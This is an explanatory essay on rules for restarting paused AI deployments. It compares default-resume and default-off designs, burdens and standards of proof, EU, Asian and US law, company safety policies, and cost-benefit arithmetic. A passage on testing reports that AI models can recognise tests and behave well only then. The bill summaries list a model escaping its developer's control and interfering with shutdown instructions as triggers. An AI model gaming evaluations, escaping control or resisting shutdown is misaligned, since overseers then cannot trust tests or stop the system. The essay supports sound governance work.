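# Should paused AI deployments restart by default or require affirmative approval?

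## What a pause is and the ways it can end

Companies and public authorities sometimes switch off an AI system that people are already using, because it has done harm or because someone has found a fault that could cause harm. If they might want to switch it back on, they need a rule for when it may return. Either the system returns at a set time unless somebody steps in, or it stays off until somebody approves its return.

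Both kinds of pause are in daily use outside AI. When the price of a US stock stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange stops trading in it for five minutes. Under the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan, the US rules on such halts, the exchange may add another five minutes, and then all markets may resume without anyone certifying that the price is right. A drug trial on clinical hold follows the opposite rule. According to *IND Application Procedures*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guide for companies testing new drugs, the company must answer every deficiency in writing, and the agency then has 30 days to review the answer. Even if the agency misses that deadline, the trial may not proceed until the agency tells the company that the hold is over.

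### What counts as a pause

A pause is a suspension of all or part of an AI system's operation, ordered with the intention that it can end. Three other measures look similar.

A pause can end in permanent withdrawal. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures that a developer can take against a model already in use. Four are forms of shutdown: pulling the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, decommissioning it, and a moratorium on redeployment until independent reviewers approve. Decommissioning can include destroying the data and equipment, which leaves nothing to restart. The moratorium is a pause with a set condition for restarting. Market removal and powering off could be temporary or permanent, depending on what the company intends and what it keeps. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Lieu introduced in the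 U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 and that is not law, would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its operating records. This would preserve evidence and keep a restart possible.

Legal terms are a poor guide to whether a system can return. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a "recall" as any measure to get a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled, and a "withdrawal" as any measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Neither definition depends on whether the system may come back, so a "withdrawn" system is not necessarily permanently removed.

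A delayed first release is also not a pause, because nobody depends on the system yet and there is no record of live use. The FDA uses the term "clinical hold" both for delaying a proposed trial and for suspending one under way, but a suspension affects patients already on the drug, who are expected to come off it unless the agency lets them continue.

Finally, a partial restriction leaves the system running in a weaker form. O'Brien and colleagues give the examples of a cap on prompts per hour, a filter on outputs and a list of approved users. In one of their invented scenarios, a company caps prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers, spends several months tracking down the people who misused the model, and then lifts the cap. The line between a restriction and a pause is blurry. Temporarily switching off one function entirely, such as a chatbot's web browsing, is a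 pause of that function, while slowing it down is a restriction.

### Who orders it, and who can end it

A developer can suspend its own model and, if no outside order is in force, can decide by itself to restart it. The law may also require it to act. Article 20 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that does not conform to the Act to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Within the company, different people may hold the power to stop a model and the power to restart it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a security team that knows by five in the morning that users' requests to a model have been hacked, but does not know how or by whom. The team shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, as the company's response plan allows. For redeployment, they want a separate authorisation process with extensive testing and, ideally, outside auditors.

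A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses someone else's system in its own work, can stop its own use. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the EU rule that a deployer must suspend a high-risk system and inform both the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed. This duty and the provider's duty to correct apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The deployer's restart affects only its own users. The deployer usually cannot repair the model, so it has to rely on the developer for evidence that the fault is fixed.

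When a regulator orders the pause, the developer loses the power to end it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain serious incidents. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Even after fixing the fault, it would have to wait for the Secretary or the court to lift the order.

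A court order is different again, because a court usually acts at the request of one party against another, and either party can return to the court. Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), covers temporary restraining orders, which a judge can issue before hearing the other side. With two days' notice, the restrained party may ask the judge to lift such an order.

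Pauses can also overlap. If a developer stops its model on Monday and a regulator orders the same thing on Tuesday, the developer's decision to resume is no longer enough to restart the model.

### What happens if nobody acts

Suppose a heating company's support chatbot tells a customer who smells gas to relight the boiler, and a regulator suspends the chatbot on 1 March. The regulator then turns to other work, the developer files no papers, and no customer complains.

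Under a **default-resume rule**, the system may run again at a set time unless someone acts to keep it off. A chatbot paused until 15 March, for example, can answer customers again that day. Under a **default-off rule**, the system stays off until a named decision-maker approves its return. Without that approval, the chatbot would still be off in December. If the rule names nobody, or the post is vacant, the pause becomes a permanent withdrawal that nobody chose.

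A **time-limited order** lies between them. It expires on a fixed date unless the authority renews it on stated grounds. If the authority does nothing, the chatbot comes back, as it would under a default-resume rule, but an authority that still sees a danger can keep it off as long as it keeps giving reasons. Temporary restraining orders work this way in the text that Elias and colleagues reprint. An order that a judge issues without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it for the same length of time for good cause and must enter the reasons in the record, but a longer extension needs the restrained party's consent. If the party that obtained the order does not press its case at the hearing that follows, the judge must dissolve the order.

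A deadline in the text does not determine whether a pause ends by default. The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives the Secretary five days to answer a company's request for reconsideration, but the order has no expiry date, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer in time. The rule is therefore default-off. A drafter who wanted the pause to end by default could keep the five days and provide that the order lapses on the sixth.

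### Who has to prove what

Usually somebody does act. The heating company's developer says it has fixed the chatbot, the regulator is not sure that it has, and a decision-maker has to choose between them. Three more terms matter in such cases.

The **burden of production** is the duty to present evidence on a question. If the developer has this burden and sends only a letter announcing the fix, it loses at once because there is no evidence to weigh.

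The **burden of persuasion** is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question undecided. Suppose the developer sends transcripts of 2,000 test conversations about gas leaks. The advice is right in all but three, where the wording is so muddled that experts disagree about whether a customer would be in danger. On this evidence, the chatbot stays off if the developer has to show that it is safe, but comes back if the regulator has to show that it is still dangerous.

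Drafters often write "burden of proof" without saying whether they mean the burden of production, which is the duty to produce evidence, or the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which one a federal statute meant in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The statute, which governs agency procedure, gives the burden of proof to "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. Under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, injured workers won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The department argued that the statute meant only the burden of production, but the Court held that it meant the burden of persuasion and struck down the rule. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, however, uses the same phrase to mean the burden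 of production. A restart rule is safer if it names each burden separately.

The **standard of proof** is how sure the decision-maker has to be. It determines how often the burden of persuasion changes the result. Let *p* be the decision-maker's estimate of the probability that the chatbot is now safe, and let *s* be the standard, written as a probability. If the developer carries the burden, the chatbot returns only when *p* is greater than *s*. If the regulator carries it, the chatbot stays off only when the probability of danger, 1 − *p*, is greater than *s*, or equivalently when *p* is less than 1 − *s*. When *s* is 0.5 ("more likely than not"), the burden changes the result only if *p* is exactly 0.5. When *s* is 0.9, it changes the result for every *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, which probably includes most disputed cases.

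The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a dispute. Parents had challenged a school district's plan for their disabled son. An administrative judge put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district should carry the burden, the same administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the party seeking relief, here the parents. It also remarked that very few cases end in a tie, which is reasonable when the standard of proof is a probability of 0.5 but much less so when it is 0.9.

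*Schaffer* also helps explain why the default and the burden tend to go together. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted an evidence treatise that says the burden normally falls on the party that "seeks to change the present state of affairs". Under a default-off rule, the chatbot is already off, so the developer, who wants it on, would ordinarily have to make the case. When a time-limited order is about to expire, the burden moves to the authority because it is now the party making a request.

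This is a habit of lawyers, though, and a drafter can depart from it. The education statute in *Schaffer* keeps a child in the current school placement for as long as the dispute lasts, whichever side brought the challenge and so carries the burden. The interim position and the burden are separate provisions. The two burdens can also fall on different parties. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary of US rules on proof, gives the example of self-defence in a criminal trial. In some places the accused must first bring some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

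An order pausing the chatbot might expire automatically after 30 days but require the developer to file, by day 20, its test results and the logs of every past conversation about gas. The regulator would have to justify any renewal, but it would have the developer's data to do so. The order should also make a missing filing a ground for renewal, because otherwise the developer could file nothing and wait out the 30 days. An order could also do the reverse and keep the chatbot off until a hearing at which the regulator has to prove that the danger remains.

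### Two ways to get it wrong

A **mistaken restart** brings a system back while the hazard is still present. It first harms the people the hazard reaches, such as the customer with the gas leak and the neighbours, who never used the chatbot. The developer may later face lawsuits and lose trust. **Needless delay** keeps a system off after the hazard has gone, or when there never was one. The developer loses revenue from the first day, perhaps to a less careful competitor, and users lose a service they depended on.

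A pause can create safety risks as well as financial losses. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model can break the applications other companies have built on it, which in some industries could lead to deaths. They suggest that developers and safety-critical customers agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Better fallbacks reduce the harm from a needless delay.

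If everyone forgets about the chatbot, a default-resume rule or an expiring order risks a mistaken restart, and a default-off rule risks needless delay. The developer is less likely to forget than the people a mistaken restart would hurt, because it feels each day of delay and most of them do not yet know they would be affected. The developer therefore has reason to press for a decision, and sometimes its customers do too. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers whose contracts guarantee a minimum running time to include exceptions, so that the guarantee does not push them into redeploying a dangerous model.

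The law can also shift the cost of a mistake. Under the court rule that Elias and colleagues reprint, a party that wants a restraining order must first put up security to cover the other side's losses if the restraint proves wrongful. A company that gets a rival's chatbot switched off without good reason may therefore have to pay for the delay out of that security. The federal government and its agencies are exempt from putting up security.

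## What AI laws and company policies now say about restarting

Most AI rules contain little about restarting a paused system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, technical standards and company policies written to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to be able to stop one: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, and two instruments each from Korea and China. None of the seven fully specifies when operation may resume. Perez also found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence.

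The survey leaves out vehicle codes and other laws governing activities that existed before AI entered them. A regulator that suspends a robotaxi's permit is using one of those laws, which may well have its own rules on reinstatement. The gap is therefore in laws specifically about AI, and a company that receives a suspension order should read the statute it cites before concluding that no restart rule exists.

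### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez also studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed beforehand. He then removed the incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

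Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product. Agencies and other executive bodies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, platforms or cloud providers imposed 34, and automatic technical cut-offs caused 32. If pauses follow the same pattern, the only restart rule will often be the company's own policy.

The 80% figure is easy to misread because Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days. The incident still counts as "no stop", although someone drafting a restart rule would call it a pause. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it is unlikely to include stops that prevented harm. The classification has no category for what happened to a system afterwards, so the study gives no figures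 on restarts.

The finding about why systems kept running is weaker. Perez judged that in 632 of the 972 cases, a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing. In 506 of these (80%), the missing element was legal or institutional authority rather than technology. But the two models gave the same answer on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. Perez also decided in advance to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. If the cases where he used that rule to settle differences between the models are counted as technical instead, the legal share falls from 80% to 68%. For systems that act with little supervision, 30 of 35 gaps were technical, so a legal power to pause such a system may be useless until somebody builds the means to carry it out.

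### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed stopping rules of the seven, spread over several articles with different starting dates. The duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028, but public authorities have had their enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. A national authority can therefore already act against a risky system whose deployer does not yet have a duty under the Act to suspend it.

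The Act sets no end date for any of these measures, so the system stays off if nobody acts. The table shows who can end each measure and under what conditions. Where the Act doesn't specify this, the entry gives the most natural reading and identifies it as an interpretation.

| Measure | Who can end it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's corrective action (Art. 20) | The provider | The system conforms to the Act |
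| Deployer's suspension (Art. 26(5)) | The deployer, for its own use | Not stated; presumably the deployer no longer has reason to see a risk |
| National measure against a non-compliant system (Art. 79) | The national authority | Not stated; presumably the system now complies |
| National measure against a compliant but risky system (Art. 82) | The national authority | The system no longer presents the risk |
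| National measure for missing formalities (Art. 83) | The national authority | Not stated; presumably the provider has supplied what was missing |
| Commission measure against a general-purpose model (Art. 93) | The European Commission | Not stated |

A provider that withdraws or disables a system under Article 20 of the EU AI Act must tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. It doesn't need anyone's approval to bring the system back. Unless an authority intervenes, the provider decides for itself whether it has fixed the problem.

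The deployer's position is more difficult because, once it has suspended a system and reported the risk, neither the provider nor the authority has a deadline for answering. A hospital that suspends a diagnostic tool, reports the risk and hears nothing has to decide alone whether to switch the tool back on. Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions for use and that deployers cannot inspect the model, so the hospital will have to rely mostly on the provider's word. Deployers would benefit from specifying in the purchase contract what evidence the provider must send after a suspension, and how soon.

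Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a non-compliant system to be a risk must first give the operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator fails to, the authority takes "provisional measures", which can include a ban or a recall. Under Article 79(8), if neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months of being notified (30 days for practices that the Act prohibits outright), the measure is deemed justified rather than lapsing, which may make a suspension harder to undo. If there is a dispute and the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state has to restrict the system.

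Article 82 comes nearest to a restart standard. It covers a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and it requires the operator to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk". A return therefore depends on the risk being gone, but the article does not say how sure the authority must be, or whether the operator must prove that the risk is gone or the authority that it remains. As the arithmetic in the previous section showed, the answers to these two questions can decide a close case.

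The Commission oversees general-purpose models, the large models on which many other products run. Article 93 lets it "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article sets no time limit on the measure and no procedure for having it lifted. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model themselves if its systemic risks are unacceptable. Each signatory decides what is acceptable, so in effect it also decides when the model may return.

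### Vietnam, Korea and China

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, has the clearest division of responsibilities. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. State agencies can also require a suspension, a recall or a "reassessment". The law lists these as separate measures and does not make a system's return depend on the result of a reassessment, though an agency could sensibly impose that condition. By default, systems already running when the law took effect may continue for 12 months before they have to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, unless the authority determines that they pose a risk of serious harm.

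In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that a power spread across the government would work in a real emergency. It would also cause trouble afterwards, because the law does not name an agency that can declare the emergency over. A company could reasonably ask the agency that made the request whether the emergency is over, but another agency could make a fresh request the next day.

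A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the Minister of Science and ICT order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties. Perez reads the law to mean that a company offering a high-impact system without the required safeguards could have to stop offering it until they are in place. This amounts to a fairly objective restart condition, since the law lists the required safeguards, such as a risk management plan and assigned human oversight.

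China's two sets of rules tie suspension to a provider's failure to correct problems. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators can order a correction within a set period, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. The 2026 measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, also require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service itself and keep the relevant records. Those records would be useful evidence when the provider wants to restart. Under both sets of rules, a provider can presumably restart once it has corrected the problem, though neither sets out a procedure for approving the correction.

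### The United States

No US federal statute gives officials a general power to pause AI systems. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order gives officials no power to halt a model, so it has no rule for restarting one.

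Later that month, the Commerce Department nonetheless used an export-control directive to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counts this among several steps that it says add up to "a de facto licensing regime". A company in this position must look for its restart conditions in export-control law and whatever the department tells it, because no AI statute sets them.

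California's AI Transparency Act is the only American law among Perez's seven. If a licensee alters a generative AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, which keeps running for everyone else. The revocation provisions do not specify how a licensee can regain its licence.

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, neither of which is law, would create federal powers to pause a model. They would set opposite defaults for restarting it.

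**The AI Kill Switch Act** (H.R. 9917) is a U.S. House of Representatives bill that the previous section described as default-off because its shutdown orders have no expiry date. It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills ten or more people or causes $100 million in damage, and interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.

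The order would thus rest on a past incident, so fixing the fault would not remove the ground for it. The bill lists no conditions for lifting the order and does not say who must prove what. The company's deadlines for asking the Secretary to reconsider and for going to court both start when the order is issued, so both would have passed if the repair took 70 days. The Secretary could presumably still withdraw the order, but the company would have no stated right to an answer, and running the system in defiance of the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

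**The FRONTIER Act.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would use time-limited orders instead. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this broadly means a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as the model escaping its developer's control. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists Republican and Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July.

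Under the July text, a pause would run as follows.

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
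3. While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs a full written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The final order lapses after 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

If the Secretary makes one full finding and does nothing more, the model can return after at most 135 days. The bill also bars the Secretary from following an expired provisional order with another against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

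An order can be lifted before it expires. Every order has to state the criteria for its own withdrawal and, where a repair could remove the danger, describe the repair. The Secretary must lift the order if those criteria are met or if lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The second ground protects a developer whose order has badly chosen criteria. A developer can apply for withdrawal, and the Secretary has 14 days to grant or deny the application. The clause sets no consequence for missing that deadline, so the developer would then have to wait for the order to expire.

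The burden of persuasion probably shifts between stages. The Secretary bears it at the hearing and, in effect, at each renewal. The withdrawal clause doesn't say who bears it, but the usual legal approach, illustrated by *Schaffer*, would place it on the developer as the party asking for a change. A developer with inconclusive evidence might therefore do better to wait until the order nears its expiry than to apply early for withdrawal, particularly as the Secretary can summarily reject a second application that contains no new facts. The Secretary's burden at the hearing may be light, since "adequate evidence" sounds less demanding than "more likely than not".

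A developer generally cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, and suing does not suspend the final order. The court can set aside the final order only on limited grounds, such as that the order is arbitrary or unlawful.

Developers often repair a model by training it further. Unless a suspension order says otherwise, it also covers any version made by modifying the original model's weights, and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. A developer therefore cannot retrain a suspended model and release it under a new name. But a repaired version also starts out suspended, and no one can use it until the Secretary allows it or the order expires.

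A time-limited order keeps a model paused only if the authority can renew it in time. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security on each finding, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set that office up. The office would also have to write rules, license independent evaluators and review incident reports. If it had too few staff to help prepare a new finding within 90 days, a dangerous model could return to use. Congress could reduce that risk by funding the office properly, or by allowing one short extension while a finding is under way.

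Perez recommends a similar design for emergency orders, although he lists only the AI Kill Switch Act among proposals in Congress. He wants each order to give reasons, state the conditions for resumption, say who may certify that they are met, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that the order is necessary. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who imposed the order judges whether the conditions are met.

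Perez also discusses proposals for the opposite approach, in which computer chips work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. If nobody renewed it, the system would shut down even if nobody had ordered a pause. He cautions that much would depend on who decides on renewal and on what evidence.

### Company policies

When no authority has ordered the pause, the developer's own policy may be the only source of rules on restarting. The three best-known policies mainly cover whether to develop or release a model. Perez (October 2026) found that none of them commits developers to building in the ability to interrupt a running model.

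Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, describes three scenarios that differ in what its competitors are doing. In two of them, the company commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", which lets Anthropic decide when the delay begins and ends. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, allows external deployment once the company has determined, before release, that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. A developer could apply the same test to a paused model, but the framework doesn't require this and has no provision for models already in use. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach every user, but it doesn't require them to plan how they would restart the system.

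OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, has the most explicit exit condition. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework's highest level of dangerous capability, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is formally a default-off rule, since work does not resume automatically after a deadline. However, the rule covers development and does not specify when a suspended product will return to customers. A halt may also be narrower than it sounds. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it paused some internal activities while development continued.

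The exit condition is arguably circular. Development stops because the existing safeguards are not good enough for a Critical model, and it resumes when OpenAI has specified safeguards that are. OpenAI decides both what counts as good enough and whether it has met that standard, so even an outsider who knew every test result could not tell from the rule whether the halt should end. Read literally, the word "specified" also lets development resume once the safeguards are written down, before anyone has built or tested them.

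A company can reasonably decline to set out a complete list of safeguards in advance, because nobody can write a detailed list for abilities that no model has yet shown. A list written in 2025 might have been obsolete by the time OpenAI needed it. But a company could still commit to publishing its standard before judging its own safeguards against it, or to letting somebody else judge them. Either commitment would remove the circularity without requiring anyone to predict the technology.

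## How to choose the default and place the burden of proof

A pause should end when keeping the system off costs more than running it. Let *q* be the probability that the hazard is still present, *L* the expected loss from running the system for one more period if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by keeping the system off for that period. The system should restart when

*q* × *L* < *B*,

or, put another way, when *q* is below *B*/*L*.

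Suppose the heating company's chatbot is worth $2 million a week to the company and its customers together, and a week of bad advice about gas leaks would do $50 million of harm. The limit is then 2/50, or 4%. If there is a 30% chance that the fault is still there, running the chatbot for a week would do $15 million of harm on average for a gain of $2 million, so it should stay off.

*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) weighs the two kinds of mistake and reaches the same comparison. Prohibiting a harmful activity prevents the harm but loses any benefit the activity would have brought, for a net gain of *L* − *B*. Prohibiting a harmless one loses the benefit, *B*. For a single decision, the pause is worth continuing if *q*(*L* − *B*) > (1 − *q*)*B*, which simplifies to *qL* > *B*.

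No single standard of proof therefore suits every restart. Kaplow writes that the right probability "could be anything". He compares an ordinary driving licence with a licence to carry hazardous substances, for which an examiner should be much surer that the applicant is safe. "More likely than not" would be the right standard only if *L* were exactly twice *B*. For the chatbot, where *L* is 25 times *B*, the decision-maker should be at least 96% sure that the fault is gone.

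In Kaplow's model, a tribunal always hears the evidence and decides, so the default matters only in a tie. For a paused deployment, the default also matters when nobody brings evidence or nobody decides. If everyone forgets about the chatbot, a default-resume rule loses $13 million a week on average when *q* is 0.30, and a default-off rule loses $1.5 million a week when *q* is 0.01. Whoever drafts the order should therefore estimate what *q* will be on the day the order expires if nobody has acted by then.

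### Whether time makes the system safer

Some hazards fade with time. Attackers who have been flooding a chatbot with malicious requests may give up, and a false rumour about a polling station stops mattering once the election is over. If *q*, the chance that the hazard is still present, starts at 0.30 and halves every week, it reaches the limit of 0.04 after about 2.9 weeks. It would then be sensible to restart the deployment after three weeks without anyone's approval. Trading halts rest on a similar assumption that panic fades, which the next section examines.

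For a hazard with half-life *h* and a starting probability *q*₀, the timer should run for *h* × log₂(*q*₀*L*/*B*). Doubling the estimate of *L* adds only one half-life to the timer, so a drafter can be fairly wrong about the size of the loss and still choose a reasonable timer. An error in the half-life matters more: if the half-life is actually two weeks, the chatbot restarts on day 21 with *q* at about 0.11, nearly three times the limit.

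A lasting defect, by contrast, does not go away on its own. If the chatbot learned from bad training data that customers should relight the boiler when they smell gas, it will give the same advice next year, so *q* stays at 0.30 unless a repair or new evidence changes it. The order should therefore be default-off, or should expire only if the authority has a real opportunity to renew it.

Often nobody knows at first which kind of hazard it is. Suppose the 30% consists of a 20% chance of a fading attack and a 10% chance of a lasting defect. After three weeks, the attack accounts for only 2.5 percentage points, but *q* is still 0.125, and it won't fall below 0.10 however long the timer runs. A timer is safe only if the chance of a lasting defect is below the limit. Some hazards grow during a pause. If somebody publishes a working attack, more people will be able to use it a month later.

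### How much a passed test proves

Suppose 300 of 1,000 paused systems like the chatbot still have the fault, and a test catches 80% of defective systems but wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. The test passes 60 defective systems and 630 sound ones, so 8.7% of the 690 that pass are still dangerous. If those 690 take a second, independent test of the same accuracy, 12 defective and 567 sound systems pass, and 2.1% of those that pass are still dangerous.

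| Test results so far | *q* | Expected loss from a week's running | Restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | $15 million | No |
| One pass | 0.087 | $4.3 million | No |
| Two independent passes | 0.021 | $1.0 million | Yes |
| One pass and one fail | 0.43 | $21.6 million | No |
| One fail | 0.77 | $38.7 million | No |

Passing both tests would justify a restart as long as *L* is below about $97 million a week. A regulator and a developer may find it easier to agree that the loss is below that figure than to agree on the loss itself. Testing also needlessly delays some sound systems, since 133 of the 700, or 19%, fail at least one test.

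The starting figure matters as much as the test. Kaplow observes that doctors would never interpret a diagnostic test without considering how common the disease is, and that the same applies when a tribunal decides what to permit in future. If 70% of systems that come back from this kind of repair still have the fault, two passes leave *q* at 0.10, and a third is needed to bring *q* below the limit. A regulator that records which repairs worked can estimate the starting figure better than one that starts afresh each time.

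The calculation also holds only if the decision-maker sees every result. If a developer takes the test up to five times and reports only that it passed, a defective system has a 67% chance of passing at least once, so the reported pass lowers *q* only from 0.30 to 0.22. A restart rule should therefore require the developer to register each test before running it and to file all the results, including failures.

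Repeated tests are rarely independent. If the first test missed the fault because none of its questions mentioned a pilot light, the same test will miss it again, and *q* will stay at 0.087. New questions from the same team may also miss it, because the team has the same idea of what went wrong. To bring *q* below 0.04 in this example, a second test would have to catch at least 61% of the defective systems that passed the first. An outside team that has not seen the first test is more likely to write one that does.

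A further difficulty with AI models is that they can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, cite evidence of this and warn that more capable models will do it more often. This makes test results unreliable, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of them. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real conversations from before the pause, or by examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Wasil and colleagues considered the methods for examining internal workings immature in 2024.

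### When nobody can undo the restart

The rule so far depends on someone being able to switch the system off again next week. Suppose the heating company hired temporary staff to answer the phones during the pause. If it restarts the chatbot, it will let them go, and it will need ten weeks to replace them before it can pause the chatbot again. Let *q* be 0.03, just below the limit. Restarting now is worth $0.5 million a week on average, or $5 million over the ten weeks. Waiting a week for one test with the accuracy described above, and restarting only if the chatbot passes, is worth about $13 million. Restarting now is better only if *q* is below about 0.01, a quarter of the ordinary limit.

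The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices of this kind, such as whether to build on wild land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, used a simple two-period model to show that a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning more later will underestimate the advantage of holding back. The amount of the underestimate is the "quasi-option value", which is never negative. Fisher and Hanemann also quoted Arrow and Fisher's caution that an irreversible step can still be right if its benefits are large enough. In a paper on investment, the economist Bernanke wrote that the condition for going ahead is that the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

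Irreversible harm, such as a death from a gas explosion, already counts towards *L*. The limit falls further only if the restart itself is hard to reverse. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case, because no later order can bring back the copies people have downloaded. If the company could switch the chatbot off at any moment and run the test while customers were using it, the ordinary limit of 0.04 would apply and the company should restart the chatbot now.

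Waiting also gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. An order that keeps a system off "pending further information" should therefore identify the information, who will collect it and when they expect to have it.

Sometimes only a restart can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning" and give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Similarly, testers can check the chatbot's advice on gas without a restart by posing as customers. Other faults may appear only when thousands of real people use a system in ways that no tester imagined, which is an argument for restarting on a small scale. The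 right scale depends on how quickly the information comes in. If the first 500 conversations would reveal almost everything, the restart doesn't need to begin with 50,000.

### The case for making the developer prove safety

The developer has most of the evidence, including the logs, the training data and the model itself, and can usually run a test for much less than a regulator would spend trying to reproduce the system from outside. Hay and Spier (1997), who study civil litigation, argue that a well-placed burden of proof can minimise spending on evidence. By that reasoning, the developer should bear the burden here.

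The developer also gains from restarting, and often would not pay for all the harm if restarting turned out to be a mistake. A company that collects the full $2 million a week but expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage would set its own limit at 0.4. It would restart the chatbot at *q* = 0.30, ten days before anyone had tested anything, because doing so would be in its financial interest. Making the company liable for all the harm would correct this in principle, but not if the harm exceeds what the company could pay.

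A default that the developer dislikes can also give it a reason to share what it knows. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) makes a similar argument about contracts. When a contract leaves something out, courts usually supply the term most parties would have wanted. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes supply an unwelcome term, a "penalty default", so that the better-informed party has a reason to disclose what it knows and negotiate a different term. For example, under US sales law, courts generally won't enforce a contract that doesn't state a quantity, which gives the parties a strong reason to state one.

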